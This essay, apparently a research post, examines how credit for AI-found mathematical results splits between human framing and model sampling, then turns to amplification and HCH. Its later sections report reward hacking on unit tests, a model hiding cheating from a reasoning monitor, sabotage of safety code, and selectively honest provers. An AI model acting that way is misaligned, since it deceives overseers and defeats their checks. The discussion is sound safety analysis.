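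Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that the published size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several constructions of the published size. They call the effect curious and don't explain it. The published size may be a clue, since the square root of q in it suggests using a smaller number system inside the larger one. Or the target may have kept the search from stopping at the first good approach. Either way, the mathematicians who had proved the result deserve the credit for the hint. On an open problem nobody knows the right target, though a team could try several guesses.

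Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They say it makes the most of the advice in the prompt while keeping its gist. In one problem, the goal was to overlap n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. When they wanted a rule for every n, AlphaEvolve did worse than a published construction by Keich until they suggested that construction as a starting point. AlphaEvolve then produced variations on Keich's idea, including some that work when n isn't a power of two.

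They give no figures for the difference between experts and non-experts and didn't compare the two in a controlled experiment, but their account of the first problem they attempted makes the difference believable. They had not yet thought of search mode, so they asked for a function directly and tried thousands of fixed transformations of it. This restricted AlphaEvolve too much, and it kept finding irregular functions that exploited errors in the scoring. They would set the problem up differently if they tried it again.

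ShinkaEvolve's circle packing experiment is a cleaner test. ShinkaEvolve succeeded in all three runs with an expert prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt. The expert prompt stated the best known total, 2.635, and suggested placing circles in the corners and larger ones near the centre. If the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still be split this way 20% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

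Gideoni and colleagues also gave the expert prompt to their two simple methods, and both scores fell, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for the sequential method. They suspect that somebody wrote the prompt by watching ShinkaEvolve's mistakes and adding instructions to prevent them. A hint can therefore help one system a lot and hurt another, which makes it hard to say how much insight the hint contains.

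The starting program is also a hint, but people easily overlook it because expert code often looks like a technical detail, while written advice in a prompt is visible. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) describes runs that began from different example programs and repeatedly improved the current best one. Their results developed differently, which suggests that strong starting code steers a model towards a particular region of the search space. A test that removes the written advice but keeps an expert's code will therefore overstate the generator's contribution.

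### Changing the search space

The choice of search space can matter more than any hint. The uncertainty inequality limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be concentrated, and the task is to find functions that make a certain constant as small as possible. People had restricted the search to functions made by multiplying a bell curve by a sum of four standard polynomials.

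Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials instead of four, and rescaled them because the original ones caused numerical errors. Searching within the old family had improved the result by only 0.0002, while the wider family improved it from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for all their methods.

That was not a record, since mathematicians using another formulation had already reached 0.32831 and others had announced 0.3102. When Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve choose where the polynomial touches zero, as in the earlier work, instead of its coefficients, it got down to about 0.3216. Whoever chooses the representation deserves most of the credit on this problem, and the best result is still the announced 0.3102, which AlphaEvolve didn't find.

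Gideoni and colleagues also shrank the search space by capping the radius of each packed circle at 0.1, although the best packings use radii up to about 0.13. All three methods then stopped at 2.514 instead of about 2.636. When quite different searches stop at the same value, the search space is probably the limit, and more samples won't help. Gideoni and colleagues recommend that anyone who announces a discovery disclose the hints, starting program and set-up behind it.

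### Changing the budget

Longer search improved the result on the second autocorrelation problem, where the score measures how closely a certain combination of a function with itself resembles a flat block. The record was 0.8892, and a quick AlphaEvolve run raised it to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which calculate the direction in which a small change helps most. Georgiev and colleagues then let their own run continue. After a few hours, AlphaEvolve also found that gradient-based methods work well, and several hours later it reached 0.961.

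Most of that gain came from a longer search. But the researchers continued because a rival result had shown that a better one was possible, so people again supplied that knowledge.

Astra settled two Erdős problems on every attempt, so massive sampling contributed nothing to those results. The credit belongs to the model's training and to the people who posed and formalised the problems. By contrast, the 512-point cap depended heavily on sampling, since only one in 35 FunSearch runs found it.

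A search can also reveal a mistake in how researchers framed the problem. Georgiev and colleagues studied an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made it true, and used AlphaEvolve to look for polynomials that ruled out all other pairs. It couldn't rule them all out, because a few more pairs also seemed to work. The polynomials it produced helped the researchers see that they had relied on a case in which all the roots have equal size, but an odd number of non-zero real numbers of equal size can't add up to zero. Tang later proved the two corrected inequalities they proposed.

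No person had supplied that idea, at least not deliberately. But an ordinary optimiser might have revealed the same gap, so the example is better evidence for the value of searching than for the value of the language model. People also had to explain why the gap was there.

### Ernest Davis's criticisms

Davis argues that the excitement over FunSearch was unwarranted. People wrote the skeleton, the evaluator and the starting functions, while the model made small changes to one function without any information about the goal. He calls this remarkable for how shallow a mathematical understanding it shows, and he doubted that the method would work beyond a narrow class of problems. In a comment on Marcus's site, he adds that some of the FunSearch team disagreed with his evaluations but confirmed that the content was accurate as far as they had checked.

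AlphaEvolve resolves the doubt about scope fairly well. Davis himself accepted in 2025 that it had handled enough problems, of enough different kinds, to settle the question, and he contrasts it with AlphaTensor, which DeepMind could not extend beyond matrix multiplication. He still objects to calling AlphaEvolve a general tool for science, because it handles only problems whose answers a program can score.

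The random-mutation experiment partly answers the criticism of shallowness. The model was not given the goal and was not doing mathematics in the usual sense, but it still did something that random editing couldn't. AlphaEvolve's model is given the problem, expert advice and scores, so the criticism applies less to it.

Davis is harshest about the symmetry that helped FunSearch find better admissible sets. He gives Jordan Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for spotting it and using it to narrow the search. That seems too generous to Ellenberg, who couldn't have noticed the symmetry without reading FunSearch's programs. FunSearch failed on I(15,10) without the symmetry, so, as in the worked example, removing either contribution loses the result. Davis also calls this exchange between Ellenberg and FunSearch the most interesting part of the project, and notes that it depended on FunSearch producing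 readable code. The programs AlphaEvolve evolves in search mode are much harder to read, so such exchanges may become rarer.

Davis's best point about AlphaEvolve concerns how many settings users can adjust, including the context, the wording and the stages of evaluation. He says it is anybody's guess how much experience and experimentation the published results needed. Georgiev and colleagues later answered part of this by reporting their full list of problems and short set-up times. But their experiments with hints support his worry. One sentence from someone who knows the literature can change the outcome, so hours of set-up are a poor measure of human input.

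### Whether human insight is also trial and selection

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve finds results that were already within reach of current mathematics and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a new, deep insight. They suggest labelling the problems it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard".

This summary of the 67 problems is sensible but hard to test, because any problem that AlphaEvolve solves can be called within reach afterwards. It would be fairer to have experts judge which problems are within reach before the runs. The summary also covers only one system in 2025. Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture suggests that a better generator can bring more problems within reach, although experts may still disagree about how deep the new ideas are.

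On an older view, there is no line between insight and search. In a 1908 essay on mathematical invention, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sleepless night when ideas rose in crowds and collided until some of them locked together. He suggested that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas and that only the promising ones reach awareness. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed a general theory of this kind, called blind variation and selective retention, in which new ideas arise without foresight, much like genetic mutations, and people keep the ones that work. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) names Campbell and Dean Simonton, who later developed the theory, as its notable supporters. If they are right, a sudden insight is the end of a search that the thinker didn't notice, and AlphaEvolve differs from a mathematician mainly in how good its guesses are.

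*An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (Gabora, 2011) criticizes both parts of the theory, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as a test case. *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity* (2014) replies to Simonton that everyone agrees creators don't know in advance exactly how they will finish a task. If "blind" means only that, the theory has very little content. If it means that people generate ideas at random and discard the weak ones later, the theory is probably false.

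In the FunSearch comparison, random edits stalled, while edits by a model trained on human code succeeded under the same selection. This can't settle a dispute about human minds, but it does show how much it matters whether the trials are blind. If mathematicians also work by trial and selection, their trials are probably guided by training too. The theory then doesn't explain why Ramanujan needed so few tries, which is what most needs explaining. Solomonoff's appeal to earlier learning is one possible explanation.

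Selection is the harder part to imitate. In Poincaré's account, a sense of mathematical beauty picks out a combination, and the proof comes later. He noticed that when a sudden idea turned out to be false, it would often have been elegant if true. His sense of beauty was therefore fast, graded and sometimes wrong, like a reward model, and it could judge a half-formed idea that no program could yet score.

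## What this implies for amplification

Best-of-n sampling with a verifier is a simple form of amplification, because calling a model many times and using the verifier to choose among the results gives better answers than a single call. Training the model on the samples that passed is distillation, since the new model can then produce in a few tries what the old one needed many to produce. Repeating the two steps creates a loop like AlphaGo Zero's, with the verifier's verdict in place of the game's result.

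Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* sorts schemes by how the calls depend on each other. In iteration, each call receives the previous call's partial answer and continues it. In recursion, each call can make calls of its own, and HCH is recursion without a limit on the number of calls. Best-of-n is simpler than both because the calls are independent and only the verifier combines their results. AlphaEvolve is close to iteration with selection added.

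### Two rounds of sampling and training

Suppose each sample from a model has a 1/10,000 chance of solving a problem in some family. If a team draws 30,000 samples per problem, it has a 95% chance of solving each one. Suppose the team then trains the model on the verified solutions, and this raises the chance per sample to 1/100. Now 300 samples per problem give the same 95% chance.

Before the training, a harder family had a pass probability of 1/1,000,000, so 30,000 samples would have solved about 3% of it. If training raised that probability by the same factor of 100, to 1/10,000, then 30,000 samples now solve 95% of it. The team can train on those solutions and move on to a family that is harder still.

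| Problems | Samples needed, original model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30,000 | 300 | a few |
| Hard | 3 million | 30,000 | 300 |
| Very hard | 300 million | 3 million | 30,000 |

At the DeepSeek price of $0.0072 per attempt, 30,000 samples cost $216 and 300 million cost $2.16 million. Two rounds on 1,000 problems each, at 30,000 samples per problem, would cost $432,000 plus checking and training, so the loop could pay for itself on a single problem that would otherwise take 300 million samples.

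The example assumes that what the model learns from one family carries over fully to the next. If training raised the pass probability on the hard family only tenfold, 30,000 samples would solve 26% of it, which would still provide training data for another round. If the increase were negligible, the loop would stop. A team can't infer the size of the increase from the problems it has already solved, so it has to test the new model on harder ones.

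The loop also needs enough problems at every level of difficulty. If pass probabilities follow the power-law distribution described earlier with b = 1/3, about 3.6% of problems have a pass probability between 1/1,000,000 and 1/10,000, and only 0.8% have one between 1/100,000,000 and 1/1,000,000. Getting 1,000 problems from the lower range would require collecting roughly 130,000. This helps explain why AlphaProof's developers generated 80 million formal statements.

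*Capability amplification*, a post by Christiano, uses the term "obstruction" for the point where such a loop stops, meaning a quantity that the amplification procedure cannot always increase. In verified sampling, the pass probability is an obstruction on any problem that the model practically never solves and that has no easier related problems to train on. The Pythia models that failed every CodeContests problem were in this position, because 10,000 samples per problem gave them no correct solutions to learn from.

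### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called this kind of loop expert iteration. A slow search, the expert, finds good moves in many game positions. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate those moves and then guides the expert's next searches. DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero.

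Each round's gain depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. In the sampling example, the search raised success from 0.01% to 95%, but the trained model succeeded only 1% of the time on a single try. Training therefore kept about half of the 13 bits of selection that the search supplied.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The first expert was a tree search that simulated 10,000 games per move and used no neural network. After training on 400,000 of the expert's moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without searching.

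The apprentice then guided the search. The guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games, although running the network halved its speed. An unguided search with twice as many simulations, which takes about as long as the guided search, won only 56% of games against the original, so better proposals helped far more than extra search. Over many rounds, the apprentices comfortably surpassed the experts from earlier in training.

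The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. The researchers couldn't get the most recent versions of MoHex, so they claimed only that their program was competitive with the best.

What the apprentice imitates matters too. One network learned to predict the move the search chose, and another learned how the search divided its effort among all the moves. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was modestly stronger, by about 50 Elo points, because it had learned that some wrong moves are nearly as good as the best one. A team that trains a language model on verified samples could use graded scores in a similar way, but a pass/fail verifier does not provide them.

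Unlike most verifiers, a game also guarantees that someone eventually succeeds. One comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* points out that this keeps the network from drifting away from reality, and a reply agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general. A later comment notes that even a game between two random players has a winner. Lean's verdicts are equally definite, but a random generator would almost never get a positive one, because practically all of its proofs would fail.

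### What amplification needs when there is no verifier

Christiano proposed amplification for tasks that lack a cheap verifier. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives examples such as setting economic policy and designing a transit system. People can't judge the results well enough to train a model on their verdicts, and waiting ten years to see how each transit system turns out would take too long.

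The method starts with a person and a model that initially answers at random. The person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the model and combining the replies. The model then learns to predict the person's final answer, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. The only standard for a good answer is how the person chooses the subquestions and weighs the replies, because the process has no external check.

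Amplification works only if a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small. Christiano and colleagues say a ten-copy team that performs 10% better would still provide a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another and have no office politics, so coordinating them should be easier than running a human organisation.

The researchers tested the training loop on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In another task, the model had to apply a fixed shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. To apply it 2k times, the algorithm queried the model for an item's position after k shuffles, then queried it again starting from that position.

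The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The hand-written algorithm answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. These results show that the loop can be stable without outside answers. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

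Errors can accumulate in this kind of loop. For 63 shuffles, the question splits five times before it reaches single shuffles. If distillation made 1% of otherwise correct answers wrong at each level, and the errors were independent, the model would answer only about 73% of the deepest questions correctly. A verifier could catch many of these errors before they entered the training data.

One of the artificial tasks already includes a small search. To find the first step of a shortest path, the algorithm takes one candidate from the model and a second that either comes from the model or is a random neighbour. It checks that both are neighbours of the starting point, then uses the model's distance estimates to choose between them. This is best-of-two sampling with an exact check followed by an imperfect scorer. It works because the network has 64 points and 128 one-way links, so each point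 has about two neighbours.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues say that with an external measure of quality, a person would not need to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever worked best. This describes FunSearch and AlphaEvolve quite well, so their successes are limited evidence about amplification, which its inventors wanted mainly for tasks without such a measure.

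### An argument for letting sampling supply the insight

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists obstacles that might defeat his approach completely. One is that some important parts of thinking might be "too big to safely learn from a human, yet can't be safely decomposed". Verified sampling suggests a way around part of this obstacle:

1. Some insights may not divide into small pieces of reasoning.
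2. An insight often produces something, such as a formula or a proof, that a program can check without knowing how anyone thought of it.
3. If a generator has a usable pass probability, sampling will eventually produce that object whole.
4. The workers in an amplified system therefore only have to divide up the checking.

The argument is sound for some problems, but each step has limits. Nobody has shown that any insight is indivisible, and failing to divide one is weak evidence that it is. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the argument much, because if every insight could be divided, amplification would depend less on sampling.

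The second step holds for cap sets and for theorems with a correct formal statement. It fails for research agendas and most policy questions, where Wentworth's doubts about verification are strongest. These are also the questions for which Christiano wanted amplification.

The third step depends on how the number of samples compares with the pass probability. A million samples is plenty if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing, but nearly useless if the chance is one in a trillion. Astra's 172 failed attempts at 56 Erdős conjectures suggest that current generators are often in the second situation. Training on easier problems can raise the pass probability, but only where what the model learns carries over to the harder ones.

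The argument also leaves out the choice of what to sample. FunSearch needed people to write the skeleton and to notice the symmetry that made it possible to find the largest admissible sets. AlphaEvolve matched the published size for Nikodym sets only after a person told it which size was possible. If framing a problem is an insight that can't be broken into smaller steps, sampling moves the difficulty to the framing rather than removing it. A system could also sample framings, but it would have to run a whole search to score each one. That is affordable if a search costs a few dollars, but not if it costs $50,000.

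Checking divides well in Lean because the kernel can check each step of a proof separately. Other arguments are harder to divide. A 50-step plan has 50 steps to check individually, but 1,225 pairs of steps that might conflict. ChatGPT's draft proof for the matching problem had a fault of this kind, because someone who read only the part that used the faulty map would have had no reason to doubt it. Giving each worker only a small piece can therefore make the checking worse, even if the work was easy to divide.

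### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

Zhu's question about Ramanujan concerns Christiano's demanding standard of epistemic dominance. A system epistemically dominates a computation if it is better informed than the computation, including about anything it has worked out but not reported. Christiano hoped that HCH could dominate any computation using only a small multiple of that computation's budget. If so, people could use HCH to oversee a powerful AI without worrying that the AI had relevant information they lacked.

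One commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thinks that people exaggerate Ramanujan's flashes of insight. In the street puzzle, the condition x² = n(n+1)/2 becomes y² − 2z² = 1 if y is 2n+1 and z is 2x. This is Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute, and Ramanujan had spent an enormous amount of time on continued fractions.

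The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before going to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan had already recorded in a notebook that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two ways, so his famous remark about it was not a sudden discovery.

This makes Ramanujan a weaker counterexample than Zhu supposed, because HCH could divide the street puzzle into simplifying the condition, recognising Pell's equation and applying the known method. But if no one in the tree had seen the equation before, the tree would first have to rediscover a good deal of number theory.

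Sampling can also get surprisingly far on this puzzle. A program that tries every n up to 500 finds four streets that work, with 1, 8, 49 and 288 houses. Suppose someone guesses that each number is a times the previous one, plus b times the one before that, plus c, where a, b and c are fixed whole numbers from −10 to 10. There are 9,261 such rules, and exactly one fits. It multiplies the previous number by 6, subtracts the one before that and adds 2. This rule gives 1,681 as the next number, and a street of 1,681 houses does work, with x = 1,189.

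That rule generates every solution, as Ramanujan's continued fraction did, although a mathematician would still have to prove that it does. A person in HCH who took a minute per rule would need about 154 hours, and many copies could share the work. The program needed no insight into Pell's equation, but somebody had to decide to look for a rule of this form. Without that decision, the search might cover all of the roughly 10¹³ formulas of ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, which would take about 85 million working years at a minute each.

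HCH could in principle carry out Levin's universal search, because each step is simple, and so solve any problem with a fast check and a reasonably short solution method. The computation required would double with every bit in the method's description, which is far from the small multiple of the budget that Christiano hoped for. In practice HCH would need good proposals from the person at the top and her copies. Copies given the same question will tend to give the same answer, much like a language model at zero temperature. To get variety, she would have to vary the question, and even then every proposal would draw on the same education.

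A trained model could supply better proposals. Christiano and colleagues note that distillation discards the tree, so the model may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. It might therefore develop something like Ramanujan's intuition by training on answers that people reasoned out explicitly. The people in charge would then have to decide whether they can rely on an intuition they don't understand.

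#### Christiano's reply

Wei Dai raised the worry about how much work it could take HCH to reverse-engineer a Ramanujan-like theorem prover. One comment under Zhu's post suggests a less demanding rule, in which HCH labels any computation that it can't understand with its available resources as problematic. That would be safer, but it would rule out the kind of prover that makes the question interesting.

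Christiano replied that HCH may use an intuition because it works. If the prover's conjectures keep turning out to be provable, HCH can trust them without knowing where they came from. He compared this with linear regression. Running a regression is much easier than designing the same model by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. HCH needs to understand only which facts the prover knows, not everything it does.

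The difficulty starts when the same intuition also produces claims that nobody can check. Suppose a prover has been right in 10,000 checked cases. One hypothesis is that it always tells the truth, and another is that it tells the truth only where someone can check. Both predict this record equally well, so the record doesn't change their relative odds. Only general considerations, such as which hypothesis is simpler, can favour the first.

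Dai asked whether this could leave the probability of selective honesty close to 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relied on such judgements many times. Even if each judgement carried only a 1% risk, the chance that 100 independent judgements were all sound would be only 37%. Christiano questioned the 50% figure and argued that occasional errors in unchecked cases are probably not catastrophic unless the prover is deliberately steering the system towards disaster. In his view, the hard case is a prover that tells the truth to earn trust and exploit it later, because its outputs don't reveal its aims.

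The exchange makes Zhu's example less worrying for mathematics. HCH doesn't have to reproduce Ramanujan's intuition to use his theorems, since it can check their proofs. But the exchange leaves open whether HCH could judge a similar intuition about questions whose answers can't be proved.

### Trusting an answer and trusting the model

A sound verifier lets people use an answer from a generator they don't trust, but only for the property the verifier checks. A Lean proof from a hostile source is as good as any other, because only the truth of the theorem matters. With a program, properties that the tests don't check also matter. If a program has 50 places where either of two versions would pass its tests, the generator can choose from about 10¹⁵ passing programs, and some may contain a security hole.

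Sampling doesn't remove the generator's freedom over which passing program it produces. If its errors are random, few of the passing programs will have a flaw that anyone could exploit. If it has aims of its own, it can favour programs with such flaws every time, and drawing more samples won't help. A team could check for more properties or choose at random among several unrelated generators, although models trained on similar data may share the same faults.

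Training on verified answers raises a further problem, because people will use the resulting model on questions that have no verifier. AlphaGo Zero only plays Go, where the rules decide every game. A language model trained on millions of verified proofs may go on to answer questions about medicine or policy. The proofs show that the model is good at proofs, but they are very weak evidence that it is honest on other subjects. One commenter on Christiano's post about AlphaGo Zero says the hardest challenge of the approach is making the distillation step safe.

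Amplification is supposed to preserve good intentions by building the strong system from parts that already have them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that well-intentioned parts don't guarantee a well-intentioned system. Many well-meaning workers could each carry out a small piece of a method for training neural networks without understanding the whole. Together they might build a system whose aims none of them shares or could recognise. Amplification therefore can't rely on the general assumption that a system of trustworthy parts is trustworthy, and needs a narrower one.

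Verified sampling has a similar weakness, because the search can keep an answer that happens to exploit the verifier, even if every sample comes from a harmless model.

### Training against an imperfect verifier

Repeated training can turn a rare exploit into the model's normal behaviour. Suppose a team checks programs with unit tests, and the tests pass any program that uses a certain trick, such as exiting early. At first the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and uses the trick once in a million. The team trains on everything the tests accept, which makes both correct solutions and the trick a hundred times more common. The team then moves to harder problems, which the improved model again solves once in 10,000 tries. It now uses the trick just as often.

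| Round | Real solutions | Trick | Share of accepted programs that use the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 99% |

The trick takes over because it works on every problem, while real solutions have to be found again at each level of difficulty. The best time to catch it is the first round, when reading 300 randomly chosen accepted programs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the third round, the pass rate is about a hundred times what the team expected on such hard problems, which should make them suspicious.

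Something similar has happened in real training. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model being trained on coding tasks had learned to make unit tests pass without solving the tasks. A weaker model that monitored its reasoning caught much of the cheating, because the reasoning model often wrote down what it planned to do. When the researchers used the monitor to penalize such plans in the reward and trained heavily on that reward, the reasoning model learned to cheat without writing the plan down, and the monitor was no longer useful.

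In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Its researchers gave a model documents about ways to exploit coding tests, then trained it on tasks known to be exploitable. After learning to cheat, the model also did worse on unrelated checks of its behaviour, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable prevented most of this spillover, but the model still exploited the tests. Because the researchers designed the setup to make cheating likely, the experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur than of how often it does.

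Both results fit the Qwen team's conclusion that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model improves. METR's difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that cheating persisted as of June 2026. However, METR tested a finished model, and its results don't show what caused the cheating.

A human verifier faces the same pressure as a reward model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction, which might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. A person who approves one wrong answer in 1,000 from today's model may approve many more from a model trained on her approvals, because the training favours whatever convinces her. The highest-scoring answers can be wrong even when her judgement is good on average.

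Amplification is a reasonable response to this because its overseer, unlike a fixed test suite, improves along with the model. At each stage, a person with several copies of the model should be somewhat better informed than the copy she is training. But her assistants are copies of the model she is judging, so they may miss the same errors. The language-model judges that Iyengar tested on MATH often accepted the same wrong answers, and adding more of their votes didn't help. Assistants from different developers might help more if their mistakes differ.

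### What the successes show about factored cognition

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that workers who each see little of a problem can together do hard thinking. Most of the successes described above don't test this. In FunSearch, the model wrote an entire priority function for each sample, and the evaluator chose among the results. Astra's agents worked on whole conjectures. These systems made many attempts and relied on selection, and sometimes feedback, where HCH would rely on a division of labour.

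The Lean systems come closer because when a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof can work on each part separately, and the kernel guarantees that the parts fit together. On Erdős problem 125, AlphaProof proved the language model's lemmas without needing the overall strategy. A formal statement is an ideal subquestion because it includes everything the worker needs and allows an exact check of the answer.

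But the model that chose those lemmas had the whole problem as input, so the division came after an idea about how the proof should go. Finding that idea is hard. In the failed sketches, one lemma often restated the theorem, and giving that lemma to a thousand workers would be no better than giving them the theorem itself.

The basic version of the agent solved the same nine Erdős statements without AlphaProof, so delegating pieces to a specialist was not necessary for any of them, though it saved money on two. Nobody has made the same comparison on harder problems, where dividing the work might matter more.

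A direct test of factored cognition in mathematics would give two groups of instances of the same model the same compute budget and the same formal problems. One group would sample whole proofs, and the other would have to pass subquestions to workers who never saw the theorem. If the second group solved problems that the first could not, that would be good evidence for factored cognition in mathematics. The test would not cover the harder case of questions where nobody can check the answers or the subanswers.
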